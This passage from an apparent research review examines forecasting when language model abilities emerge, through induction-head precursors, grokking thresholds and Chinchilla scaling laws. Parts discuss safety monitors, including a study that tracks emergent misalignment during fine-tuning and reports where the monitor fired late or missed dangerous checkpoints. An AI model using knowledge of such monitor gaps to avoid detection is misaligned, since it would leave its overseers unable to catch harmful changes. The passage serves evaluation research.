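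The range of sizes also matters, because the failures all occurred below 160 million parameters, where Aoyama and colleagues had only their 50- and 125-million-parameter models and one Pythia. Some of the models that failed may have learned to copy and later forgotten, since the search would count any model that failed at the final checkpoint as never having learned. Baherwani and colleagues checked for reversals and found none after emergence, but Howe found that the prefix-matching score of a 70-million-parameter Pythia fell from 0.93 to 0.36 late in training.

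The effect of size may be weaker among larger models. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters improved fastest on the paper's tasks after training on similar numbers of tokens.

| Study | What it dated | Parameters | Effect of a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aoyama and colleagues | Start of the rise in attention or accuracy | 50 million to 6.9 billion | None detected |
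| Trott | Rise in previous-token attention | 14 to 410 million | Slightly earlier, steeper, higher |
| *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* | Fastest improvement on a task | 70 million to 2.8 billion | Little |
| Baherwani and colleagues | First correct answer to one prompt | 14 to 410 million | Earlier on average, fewer failures |

How much model size matters probably depends on the task's difficulty. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) trained six models, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks with the same batch size. On the hardest remainder problems, the smallest model needed 16,000 updates to reach 50% accuracy and the largest needed 5,800. For copying three digits, the smallest needed 800 and the largest 300. The largest model was slower at adding three-digit numbers, needing 13,000 updates compared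 with 7,500 for the smallest. However, Billa trained the bigger models with a lower learning rate and found that the number of updates needed for hard tasks could vary by up to 3,600 between seeds.

The findings are compatible if token count largely determines when a simple mechanism begins to form, while size and seed affect how soon a model uses it well enough to pass a particular test. Researchers could check this by measuring both when the mechanism forms and when the model passes the test in the same fifty Pythia runs, whose checkpoints are public. Until then, evaluators should use many prompts to estimate when a capability emerges, because relying on one prompt adds noise to the variation between seeds.

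### Forecasting each run from a previous-token head

Averages over seeds are of limited use to a developer with only one run under way. Howe tried to forecast each run separately, using the previous-token head as an early sign that copying would soon emerge.

He trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings but different seeds on an artificial language in which passages repeated earlier material at varying distances. He counted copying as having emerged when two consecutive evaluations of a run passed the 2-nat threshold he used for Pythia.

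This happened between 5,650 and 7,400 updates, a 1.31-fold spread. Since batch size was constant, token counts varied by the same factor. Someone who already knew that range could have forecast 6,525 updates for every run and been off by at most 875, or about 13%. With all settings fixed, token count alone is a decent predictor, so a precursor has to predict better than that to be useful.

Howe's precursor was the previous-token score in the first layer, and his alarm went off when it reached 0.10. The order of the alarms across runs almost perfectly matched the order in which the runs learned to copy, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would be a perfect match). The median alarm came 975 updates before emergence, roughly 15% of the training up to that point.

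He compared this with an alarm based on training loss, choosing the loss threshold with hindsight to favor it. The loss alarm ranked the runs equally well, again with a correlation of 0.977, but its median lead was 50 updates, and in the worst case it came 25 updates late. The loss fell because the ability to copy was already appearing. A rule that detects an event as it happens can rank runs perfectly and still give no useful warning, so a fair comparison needs lead time as well as correlation.

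Howe then used the alarm to forecast when emergence would occur. On 15 of the runs, he measured how far emergence was from 975 updates after the alarm, and set a margin meant to cover 90% of cases. The resulting forecast, 975 ± 150 updates after the alarm, was correct for all 15 of the other runs. Its 300-update window is about a sixth as wide as the full range of emergence times across seeds.

### Runs in which the ability could not form

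Howe also needed runs in which copying never emerged, because a rule that always raised the alarm would never miss an event. Public model families don't include any such runs, so he created 15 himself. Ten models were trained on the same language with all repetition removed, which left nothing to copy. The other five had only one layer, too few for an induction head. The precursor raised no false alarms on any of these runs.

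The test was easier than Howe had intended. He expected the previous-token head to form even without repetition, but it didn't. In this language the next token depended only on the current one, so attending to the previous token didn't improve a model's predictions.

Howe therefore designed a "trap" language, in which the token before the current one also helped to predict the next. This made a previous-token head useful even in a model that could never learn to copy. He trained ten models in which copying could not form, and the precursor raised a false alarm on all ten, between 650 and 4,400 updates into training.

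The revised rule required two signals at the same evaluation, the previous-token score and a slight early advantage on repeated text. Each was unreliable alone. The early advantage had given two false alarms in the trap language, and in the first set of runs it had almost no correlation with when copying appeared (a rank correlation of −0.03). But a previous-token head together with the first traces of copying suggests that the model is using the head to copy. Howe specified the combined rule before running the test, and it gave no false alarms in either language. In the ten trap-language runs that did learn to copy, it correctly predicted the order in which they learned, a median of 1,900 updates in advance.

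The trap result is the most useful part of the study for anyone designing a safety monitor. Many internal components probably serve several abilities, so the appearance of one component is poor evidence that a specific dangerous ability will follow. Howe calls his false-alarm rates "certified", which is too strong for samples this small. Zero false alarms in ten runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%, and zero in his 33 blocked runs is compatible with a rate of up to about 9%.

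### Why a fixed lead time fails

Howe tested the 975-update rule in new settings without changing it. The forecast window contained the event in all ten runs with a wider model and less repetition in the text, and in nine of ten runs with a new language.

The rule broke when he changed how fast the models learned. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and event 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. The ratio between the two times was much steadier. Across 80 runs the alarm came at a median of 0.843 of the way to emergence, with a range from 0.74 to 0.90. Turned round, this gives

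emergence point ≈ 1.19 × alarm point.

An alarm at 5,000 updates would put emergence at about 5,950. Howe's wider window, from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm point, would run from 5,550 to 6,800. He found the ratio after seeing the data, so he fixed the window before testing it at a new learning rate, where it contained all five events.

If the same ratio held for an ability that emerges at 3 trillion tokens, the warning would come at about 2.53 trillion. An 8-billion-parameter model training on 4,000 GPUs would reach 3 trillion about 11 hours later. Nobody knows why the ratio is 0.84, or whether it applies to anything except copying.

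The public Pythia checkpoints give some reason for doubt, because the precursor appeared anywhere from one to eight checkpoints before copying. Each early Pythia checkpoint is at about twice the training step of the previous one, so with a lead of two or more, the precursor would appear less than halfway to the step where copying emerged. The precursor did come before copying in every model family Howe examined. In the second generation of OLMo, for example, the previous-token head was present at 1 billion tokens, when copying was still absent.

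His evidence is narrow in other ways. He worked alone, using two-layer models, invented languages and a single graphics card, and he studied an ability whose mechanism researchers had already worked out. For most abilities that worry safety evaluators, nobody knows which component to watch.

### Precursors in larger models

No larger study has repeated Howe's forecasts. The closest study is Xu's comparison of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Xu measured how many independent directions each attention head's output spans, which can be computed without knowing what the head does. In every induction head sampled, this number was elevated at or before the checkpoint where the head first qualified as an induction head.

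This is encouraging but much weaker than a forecast. Xu chose the heads from the finished models, so the sample contains only heads that succeeded and can't give a false-alarm rate. About ten checkpoints per model are also too few to turn "at or before" into a precise lead time. Only about a third of the heads in the early or final set of induction heads were in both, so a monitor should search every head for the behaviour at each checkpoint instead of following a fixed list.

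Billa reports a far longer lead in Pythia-2.8B. His signal, RankMe, measures roughly how many dimensions a model's internal representations use on a given task. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values of those representations (their spread along each independent direction), rescaled to add up to 1, then

RankMe = exp(−Σ σᵢ log σᵢ).

RankMe is 4 when four directions are used equally and near 1 when a single direction dominates. In Billa's small models, RankMe collapsed early in training and then recovered. On addition, remainders and multiplication, the collapse came before the ability in all 54 combinations of task, model size and seed.

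In Pythia-2.8B, Billa tracked a logical deduction task that was hard for the model. RankMe reached its lowest point at step 32 and had recovered by step 1,000. Accuracy was still zero at step 10,000, then rose to 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at the end of training. He puts the gap between recovery and emergence at about 49,000 steps, or roughly 100 billion tokens.

A gap that long is less useful than it sounds. RankMe collapsed in the same early window on the seven other benchmarks Billa tested, including easy ones, so an evaluator at step 1,000 could not have told that deduction would appear around step 50,000. The gap also depends on the accuracy threshold used to define emergence, and would be about 142,000 steps at 50%. A bigger problem is that the 410-million-parameter Pythia went through the same collapse and recovery, reached 28% on the task and then fell back to 4%, which is close to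 a false alarm by Howe's standards. Billa says that RankMe cannot be used to predict when one ability will appear relative to another.

Monitors for larger models have been better at detecting a change than at forecasting one. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studied a harmful tendency instead of a skill. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as dangerous medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. The researchers tracked seven internal directions associated with traits such as honesty and power-seeking in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and used them to predict how often each checkpoint would give misaligned answers.

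The monitor missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe ones on datasets it had not been fitted to. As in the trap language, a single signal was not enough. Two Llama runs had moved equally far along the main direction of change, but one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%. Using all seven directions distinguished the two runs.

Those error rates measure how often the monitor misclassified whether a checkpoint had already crossed the danger threshold, not how much warning it gave before a crossing. The monitor fired at or before the crossing in 20 of 24 dangerous runs, and after it in the other four. Nghiem and colleagues propose using the monitor, which takes little compute, to trigger full behavioural tests. They warn that it may need recalibrating if the architecture, training method or run length changes.

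## Grokking and the number of distinct examples

In most of the runs described so far, a model that trained for longer also processed more distinct text. When small models train on the same examples repeatedly, the number of distinct examples can determine whether an ability appears and how long it takes. The best-studied case is grokking, in which a model fits its training examples early but gets new examples right only much later.

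### The modular-arithmetic experiments

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described the effect in *Grokking*. They trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters on part of a table of equations, much like a multiplication table, and tested it on the rest. One table covered division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. (For example, 5 ÷ 2 = 51, because 2 × 51 = 102, which is 5 more than 97.) Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the model had no digits to work with.

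When trained on half the table, the model got nearly all its training equations right within 1,000 updates. It barely generalised to the other half until about 100,000 updates, and took close to a million to get nearly all of that half right. Training accuracy alone would have suggested that learning was complete after about a thousandth of the updates it needed.

The team then varied how much of a table the model trained on. For a table of 14,400 equations, when the model trained on between 25% and 30% of the table, removing another 1% (144 distinct equations) added 40 to 50% to the median number of updates needed for 99% accuracy on new equations. Going from 30% to 25% would therefore multiply the median by between 1.4⁵ ≈ 5.4 and 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6. Fitting the training equations still took between 1,000 and 10,000 updates.

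This is the clearest evidence that a count of tokens processed can mislead. At these dataset sizes, every update used 512 equations, so five to eight times as many updates also meant five to eight times as many tokens. Suppose a developer recorded the token count at which the ability emerged in the 30% run, then tested the 25% run at the same count. The 25% model would fail, and the developer might wrongly conclude that it could not learn the task.

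For some tables, though, more data did not help. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the model did not generalise within the 100,000 updates allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table.

The delay can also occur outside arithmetic, and it doesn't always occur on arithmetic tasks. Power and colleagues found that training and test accuracy rose more or less together when the training set was larger. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) reports producing grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminating it on arithmetic tasks.

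### Circuit efficiency and the critical dataset size

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, offer an explanation of why the number of distinct examples matters so much. It relies on weight decay, a common penalty that keeps a model's weights small. With weight decay, training minimises

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × ‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖ is the weight norm (the overall size of the weights) and α sets the strength of the penalty.

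A model can fit its training equations using two kinds of circuit, or internal mechanism. A memorising circuit stores each answer separately, while a generalising circuit works answers out by a method that also applies to new equations. On this account, grokking happens as follows:

1. The memorising circuit forms first because it is quicker to learn. Training accuracy reaches 100% and test accuracy stays low.
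2. The prediction loss can still fall, because it depends on the model's confidence as well as on whether its answers are right. But greater confidence requires larger weights, which raise the penalty.
3. The generalising circuit forms slowly. It is more efficient, meaning that it gives equally confident answers with a smaller weight norm.
4. Training reduces the total loss by strengthening the generalising circuit and weakening the memorising one. Test accuracy rises as the generalising circuit takes over.

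The size of the dataset affects which circuit is more efficient. The memorising circuit has to store an answer for each added example, so it needs more weight norm as the dataset grows. The generalising circuit already gets new examples right, so the weight norm it needs stays the same. As an invented example, if the generalising circuit needs 100 units of weight norm and the memorising circuit needs 0.1 units per example, memorising is more efficient with 500 examples, when it needs 50 units, but less efficient with 2,000, when it needs 200. The critical dataset size is the number of examples at which both circuits need the same weight norm, which is 1,000 in this case.

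Varma and colleagues measured the weight norm needed for a given level of confidence in one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 possible equations. To get models that could only memorise, they replaced the answers with random ones. The required norm rose with the number of examples in these models, but not in models that had generalised.

The theory also predicted an effect that apparently nobody had reported. If a model has already generalised and then continues training on fewer examples than the critical size, memorising again becomes more efficient than generalising, so the model should lose its ability to generalise. This effect, called ungrokking, did occur in experiments. Below a certain dataset size, test accuracy fell sharply from 100% to nearly zero, even though the remaining training equations were all correct and the model had seen them before.

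The drop came at the same dataset size whatever the strength of the weight decay. The theory predicted this too, since stronger weight decay penalizes both circuits more without changing which one is penalized less. Most of the other arithmetic tasks tested gave the same result. Ungrokking matters to safety evaluators because a developer who narrows the training data late in a run could remove an ability that an earlier checkpoint had, or, presumably, restore one by broadening the data.

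Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and a model might end up with a mixture of both, though the theory does not imply that it must. The result would be semi-grokking, in which test accuracy rises late and stops well short of 100%. At least six of 200 runs on between 1,500 and 2,050 equations ended this way, with accuracy stopping at 83% in one example. Many other runs stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before generalising fully.

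Varma and colleagues call the critical size "an oversimplified concept". In one semi-grokking run, a model trained from scratch needed about 2,000 equations to reach 70% test accuracy. Models that had already generalised kept about 70% with only 800 to 1,000, so the threshold depends on the model's starting point as well as on the task.

Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues' million-update run didn't use any. Varma and colleagues accept that their account is incomplete, and suspect that ordinary training favors efficient circuits even without weight decay. They also don't explain why the wait grows so steeply as the dataset shrinks, which is the most important open question for forecasting.

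### Updates and tokens on either side of the threshold

Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, define the critical size by results instead of by efficiency. For them it is the smallest dataset from which a model reaches its full test accuracy. On the same addition task, they found:

| Distinct equations | Updates to reach full test accuracy | Equations processed |
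|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or 1,500 | Never (accuracy below 50%) | – |
| About 2,000 (critical size) | About 3,500 | 7.0 million |
| Ample (up to 9,576) | About 500 | 4.8 million |

The model fitted its training equations within about 500 updates at every dataset size. With ample data, it therefore generalised about as quickly as it memorised.

The last column multiplies updates by dataset size because Zhu and colleagues processed the whole training set at every update. It takes "ample" to mean all 9,576 training equations. Nearly five times as many distinct equations cut the number of updates by a factor of seven, but reduced the number of equations processed, and so the number of tokens, by only about a third. Power and colleagues' fixed batches of 512 are the better evidence on tokens.

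Zhu and colleagues also produced grokking in a model that classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. They induced it artificially by starting with weights ten times their usual size and using weak weight decay. Test accuracy stayed near 50% for about 350,000 updates and then jumped to about 87%. But the effect of dataset size was more gradual than in arithmetic. On a larger set of reviews from Yelp, discarding 90% of the data lowered accuracy by only about five percentage points. Sharp thresholds may occur mostly in tasks with one exact rule.

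More distinct data does not always speed up learning. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, Lee and No (2026) trained small transformers to fill in a grid of scores comparing two short strings of DNA letters. The models learned in the fewest updates from a dataset of intermediate size and needed more updates with larger datasets. On three-digit multiplication, extra data helped at first and then made little difference.

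So and colleagues studied a simpler task, in which each cell of a row depends on its neighbours, and traced part of the slowdown to chance patterns in small samples. These patterns help a model start learning the real rule, but they fade as the sample grows. When the team added similar patterns to the training data, models learned the rule faster, even though the test data had no such patterns. The team cannot yet predict which tasks will behave this way, so above the critical size, "more distinct data means fewer updates" is only a rule of thumb.

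### What moves the threshold

A critical dataset size varies with the task and, near the threshold, with chance, so developers can't simply look it up before training and use it to forecast.

Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained an 11,856-parameter transformer on problems such as (a × b + c × d) modulo 8 or modulo 10, with 10,000 possible inputs. With about 800 training examples, no seed generalised on the modulo-10 version. With 2,000, four of ten seeds did, compared with all ten on the modulo-8 version, which has two fewer possible answers. With 3,000, all ten seeds generalised on both versions. A shortage of data therefore caused the failures at 800 examples, although they looked like a limit on what such a small model could do.

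Ootani also changed the number of processor threads, which affects only the order of additions and therefore the rounding errors. This reversed the outcome for 49 of 300 seeds but did not detectably change the overall success rate. One run near the threshold is weak evidence about the outcome of the next, as in the long-addition experiments of Zhao and colleagues.

Model size has an effect too, and not always the expected one. In Zhu and colleagues' IMDB experiments, larger models needed more data to generalise. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that size also affects whether there is any delay between fitting the training data and generalising. They measured how many passes through the data each model needed to learn modular division, and how many it needed to memorise an equal quantity of random answers. The time to memorise followed

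passes to memorise ≈ 12 × e^(11.1 f),

where f is the share of the model's estimated storage capacity that the dataset would fill. A dataset that fills half the capacity takes about 3,100 passes, and one that fills a tenth takes about 37. Small models therefore learned the rule before they could have memorised the answers, and their training and test accuracy rose together. Larger models could memorise quickly, so they did that first and generalised later.

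A long grokking delay can thus mean that a model memorises fast rather than that it learns the rule slowly. An evaluator who wants to know when an ability appears should look at test accuracy, not the length of the delay.

### The mixture of examples

The kind of examples may matter more than their number. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-2-style model on invented atomic and inferred facts. Atomic facts were like "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". Inferred facts combined two atomic facts, as in "Barack's wife was born in 1964". They tested whether the model could complete combinations missing from its training data without writing out intermediate steps.

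With 7.2 inferred facts per atomic fact, the model fitted its training data after about 14,000 updates, and its test accuracy had not exceeded 9.2% by then. Test accuracy approached 100% only after roughly 50 times as many updates. With 18 inferred facts per atomic fact, the model reached 96.7% test accuracy before it finished fitting the training data.

Wang and colleagues explain this using circuit efficiency. If there are A atomic facts and φ inferred facts for each atomic one, a model that memorises everything must store A(1 + φ) facts. A model that looks up one fact and then the next needs to store at most 2A, because the two lookups happen in different layers and each may need its own copy of the atomic facts. Memorising therefore requires storing 8.2A facts when φ is 7.2 and 19A when φ is 18. Adding more people and facts at the same ratio increases both totals by the same factor, so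 it doesn't make generalising more efficient relative to memorising.

In the experiments too, enlarging the dataset at a fixed ratio of 9 made little difference to how many passes the model needed. Wang and colleagues concluded that researchers should speak of a critical data distribution instead of a critical size. That conclusion goes too far for forecasting in tokens, which requires both the ratio and the dataset size. A dataset twice as large takes twice as many tokens per pass, so if the number of passes stays the same, the token count at emergence doubles.

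Even after 2 million updates, the model could not combine two atomic facts if both had appeared in training only on their own, never as part of an inferred fact.

*Grokking in the Wild* (2025) extends this work to real-world questions. It reports that the required ratio is about 3.6 for slow generalisation and up to 18 for fast, and that these figures depend on the architecture. Applying them to a real corpus would require counting how often the consequences of each fact appear in it, which is much harder than counting tokens.

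### Learning from a model that already generalises

All these thresholds are for models that learn from examples alone. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) used distillation, in which a student model learns to match the probabilities a teacher model gives to each possible answer. Their teacher had already generalised on addition modulo 113, using 35% of the table. The student had to learn addition modulo 107, a related task with different answers.

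The student did not generalise when trained from scratch on 25% of its table or less. With help from the teacher, it generalised from 25% and even 20%, for both addition and subtraction. One likely reason is that a full set of probabilities contains more information than a single right answer, so the number of distinct examples understates how much information the student receives.

The title's claim of grokking "below the critical threshold" may be too strong, because the student might have generalised without distillation given enough time. Singh and colleagues stopped the 20% run from scratch after 30,000 iterations. Its training set had about 2,300 equations, and one of Varma and colleagues' models eventually generalised from 1,532 equations of a similar task, after some 18 million passes. The experiment does show that distillation can make an ability appear far sooner, in a run where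 an evaluator relying on from-scratch results would not expect it.

Singh and colleagues also found that weight norms kept rising as their models generalised, with or without weight decay. They take this as evidence against theories that attribute grokking to shrinking weights. This is a fair objection to the simplest of those theories, but less clearly to that of Varma and colleagues, who compare the norms two circuits need to reach the same confidence. As a model becomes more confident, its weights could grow even while it shifts to the more efficient circuit.

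### Delayed generalisation in pretraining

Large language models usually train on most of their text only about once, so the amount of distinct data grows with the number of tokens processed. Memorising one passage also does little to help predict the next. Token count should therefore be less misleading than it is in modular arithmetic, except where the developer repeats material many times or the corpus contains many copies of a few originals.

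Varma and colleagues give another reason to expect grokking to be less sudden in language models than in models trained only on arithmetic. The arithmetic models have just two clusters of circuits, an inefficient one that forms quickly and an efficient one that forms slowly. A language model has many circuits, for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on, which probably form at a wide range of speeds.

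*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) nevertheless reports grokking in OLMoE, the 7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Li and colleagues took ten evenly spaced checkpoints and counted a training passage as memorised once the model's loss on it was low and stayed low. The model memorised different groups of passages at different times. Accuracy on related benchmark questions rose later, with a longer lag for passages memorised later. Li and colleagues call this "local grokking" because the whole model did not change at a single moment.

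Li and colleagues' definition of memorising is the weak point. They acknowledge that in a single pass, the loss on a passage can be low before the model has trained on it, and that earlier work might have called this generalisation. In that case the lag is between two kinds of generalisation, predicting similar text and answering benchmark questions, and it isn't surprising that the questions take longer. They also grouped the benchmark questions by when the model's answers became consistently correct, which almost guarantees a jump in each group's accuracy at that point.

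*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) raises two further objections. Li and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint before running the benchmarks, so the pattern may not come from pretraining alone. They also used training loss to define grokking, without comparing examples the model had seen with examples it hadn't.

Li and colleagues found that different passages took increasingly similar routes through OLMoE's subnetworks as benchmark accuracy improved. This measure of similarity followed accuracy more closely than training loss did, with correlations mostly above 0.9 in absolute value. But the correlations come from at most ten checkpoints, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate strongly. Unlike Howe's forecasts, the measure was not tested for lead time or false alarms.

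Muckatira and colleagues designed a study to make the missing comparison. They trained models of 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on about 200 million tokens of web text, saving a checkpoint every 100 updates. They tested the models on pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert". A model is right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. The team then searched the training text for the phrase that determines which sentence is correct, here "Paula references" or "Paula reference", and split the pairs by whether the model had seen such a phrase word for word.

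In the 60-million-parameter model, the seen group reached 80% accuracy before the unseen group on five grammatical phenomena. The lag ranged from 100 to 900 updates, depending on the phenomenon and the seed. Randomly splitting the pairs into groups of the same sizes rarely produced lags as long. Training loss fell smoothly, while accuracy improved at different times for different phenomena.

The researchers began with 67 sets of sentence pairs and kept six in which they could have measured a lag. One of the six showed no lag, and they dropped it from the main analysis, leaving the five. Five out of six is still a good result, but it applies only to phenomena that small models learn neither very early nor very late.

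The models also may not have memorised the seen phrases first. A phrase is more likely to appear in web text if its words are common, and models learn common words sooner. Random splits do not rule out this explanation, because they mix common and rare words in both groups. A phrase also counted as seen if it appeared anywhere in the 2,000 updates, even after the model had begun to get that pair right. A stronger test would compare seen and unseen phrases made of equally common words.

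The 35-million-parameter model usually reached 80% on the unseen pairs before the 130-million-parameter one. Muckatira and colleagues suggest that a smaller model has less room to memorise and so must find the general pattern earlier, which would fit Song and Ye's results. However, the largest model had half the learning rate of the other two, which alone could have slowed it down.

For a forecaster, the size of the lag matters more than its cause. At about 100,000 tokens per update, a lag of 100 to 900 updates is only 10 to 90 million tokens. In a run of several trillion tokens, that delay would not change when an evaluator should test. The lag could be much longer for abilities harder than subject-verb agreement, particularly those with few distinct examples in the training text, but neither study measured that.

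## Data-scaling laws and training loss as a rival predictor

In ordinary pretraining, where most of the text is new to the model, the loss falls along a smooth curve that a short formula describes well. The formula has separate terms for model size and training tokens, so a large model trained on few tokens can have the same loss as a small model trained on many. If abilities depend mainly on the loss, the token count at which an ability appears in one model will be wrong for a model of another size.

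### The Chinchilla formula

The Chinchilla study, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, modelled the final loss of more than 400 training runs as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

- E is the loss of an ideal predictor. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters. It shrinks as models get larger, but more training text does nothing to it.
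- B/D^β is the extra loss from stopping after D tokens.

The constants come from fitting the formula to real runs, and the first published set was wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the runs by reading the positions and colours of dots on a published chart, then fitted the formula again:

| Constants | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
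| 2022, as published | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| 2022, before rounding | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| 2024 re-estimate | 1.8172 | 482.0 | 0.3478 | 2,085.4 | 0.3658 |

The Chinchilla study made two mistakes in its fit. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The fitting software also stopped before it reached the best constants, as one of the study's lead authors later confirmed.

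The correction resolved a disagreement between the study's three methods. The original constants implied that the best use of compute was about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the other two methods gave about 20, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla. This disagreement is why the study's estimates for a 10-billion-parameter model ranged from 220 to 410 billion tokens. The new constants also give about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later found that the study's advice still held under various changes to the analysis.

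The individual constants are still uncertain. The standard error on B is more than half of B, so it makes sense to work any example with both sets of constants.

### The same loss from very different token counts

Take a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens. With the re-estimated constants, its loss is

L = 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.085 = 2.259 nats,

which means that it gives the correct next token a probability of about 10% (a geometric average). Nearly all the loss it could still shed comes from its size.

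For a 70-billion-parameter model, the size term is only 0.081. It can therefore have a data term of 0.361 and still reach the same total. Solving 2,085.4/D^0.3658 = 0.361 gives D ≈ 19 billion tokens. With the published 2022 constants, the shared loss is 2.223 and the larger model needs about 37 billion tokens. (Using the unrounded 2022 constants brings this down to 28.5 billion, which shows how much the third decimal place matters.)

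The token counts therefore differ by a factor of 27 to 52, depending on the constants, while compute differs by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.6. That makes compute look like a very good substitute for loss, but the comparison flatters it. The small model has far more text than is efficient for its size and the large one has far too little, so both waste compute. Adding the most efficient model that reaches the same loss gives a fairer picture:

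| Parameters | Tokens to reach a loss of 2.259 | Tokens per parameter | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 trillion | 1,000 | 6.0 × 10²¹ |
| 3.7 billion | 79 billion | 21 | 1.7 × 10²¹ |
| 70 billion | 19 billion | 0.3 | 8.1 × 10²¹ |

Compute now varies almost fivefold. That is still much less than the variation in tokens, but it is enough to matter.

The last row is also the least trustworthy. It has 19 billion tokens for 70 billion parameters, or about 0.27 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter because the losses in those runs were much higher than the formula predicted, so a real 70-billion-parameter model would probably need more than 19 billion tokens. The first two rows don't have this problem, and their token counts still differ by a factor of 13.

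Model size also limits how far more text can lower the loss. As D grows, the data term goes to zero and the loss approaches E + A/N^α. For the 1-billion-parameter model, this floor is 2.17 with the re-estimated constants and 2.04 with the published ones. According to the re-estimate, the 70-billion-parameter model gets below 2.17 after roughly 40 billion tokens.

A developer who knows the loss at which an ability appears, L*, can rearrange the formula to find the token count for any model size:

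D = (B / (L* − E − A/N^α))^(1/β).

If the ability appears at a loss of 2.05, the re-estimated constants imply that an 8-billion-parameter model reaches that loss after about 2.7 trillion tokens and a 70-billion-parameter model after about 210 billion. A 1-billion-parameter model never reaches it, and a forecast based on tokens alone can't represent that case.

### How well a developer can forecast the loss

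This calculation needs an accurate loss curve, because a small error in loss becomes a large error in tokens. For the 1-billion-parameter model, loss is falling so slowly at 1 trillion tokens that a 0.7% error in the predicted loss could put the forecast anywhere between about 630 billion and 1.75 trillion tokens. A loss forecast can therefore be excellent by the usual standards and still be of little use for predicting when a capability will appear, especially late in the training of a small model.

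Forecast errors also grow as a scaling law is extrapolated further. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula describes the original runs well when fitted to all of them. When fitted only to the smaller runs, it predicted the larger ones increasingly badly as the gap in compute widened.

Small trial runs can also mislead when their training settings are poorly tuned. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model of 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of training settings at each scale, no law was visible. With 64 combinations, a law was visible but imprecise, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Small models are much more sensitive to these settings than large ones, so an untuned small model may have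 a high loss because of its settings rather than its size or data.

The scaling-law formula predicts the loss of a finished run. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, reaching the minimum near the end. The Chinchilla study found that a checkpoint partway through a long run has a higher loss than a model whose schedule was planned to end at that token count. An evaluator who puts the current token count into the formula will therefore underestimate the model's loss and think it is further along than it is.

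And D in the formula means fresh text. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, extended it to repeated and paraphrased text by replacing the data term with

B / (D + η × D′)^β,

where D′ is the number of repeated or paraphrased tokens and η, between 0 and 1, is how much each is worth compared with a fresh one. They trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters and found that η falls as the repeats pile up, so the total benefit levels off. It levels off sooner in larger models.

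Their fitted values imply that, for a 600-million-parameter model with 12 billion fresh tokens, repeating the data is worth at most about as much as adding fresh text four times the size of the dataset. Four extra passes are worth about 2.5 times the dataset, so the model processes 60 billion tokens but reaches the loss of one trained on about 42 billion fresh tokens. Training loss on repeated text may be lower than this because of memorisation, so held-out loss is the number to track.

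### Abilities that follow the loss

Training loss is useful for forecasting only if it predicts abilities well. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They varied only model size and token count, keeping the corpus, tokenizer and architecture the same. Their twelve benchmarks covered six kinds of task, such as reading comprehension and mathematical word problems, each in English and Chinese.

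One experiment used 28 models with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens. Each model's learning-rate schedule matched its token count. On each task, models of different sizes fell largely on the same curve of benchmark score against loss. A small model trained on many tokens scored about the same as a larger model trained on fewer if they had the same loss.

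The other experiment used three models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested about every 43 billion. Scores on eight of the twelve benchmarks improved steadily from the start. Scores on the other four stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise in all three models. These four were the broad exams MMLU and C-Eval, and the math word problems in GSM8K and its Chinese translation.

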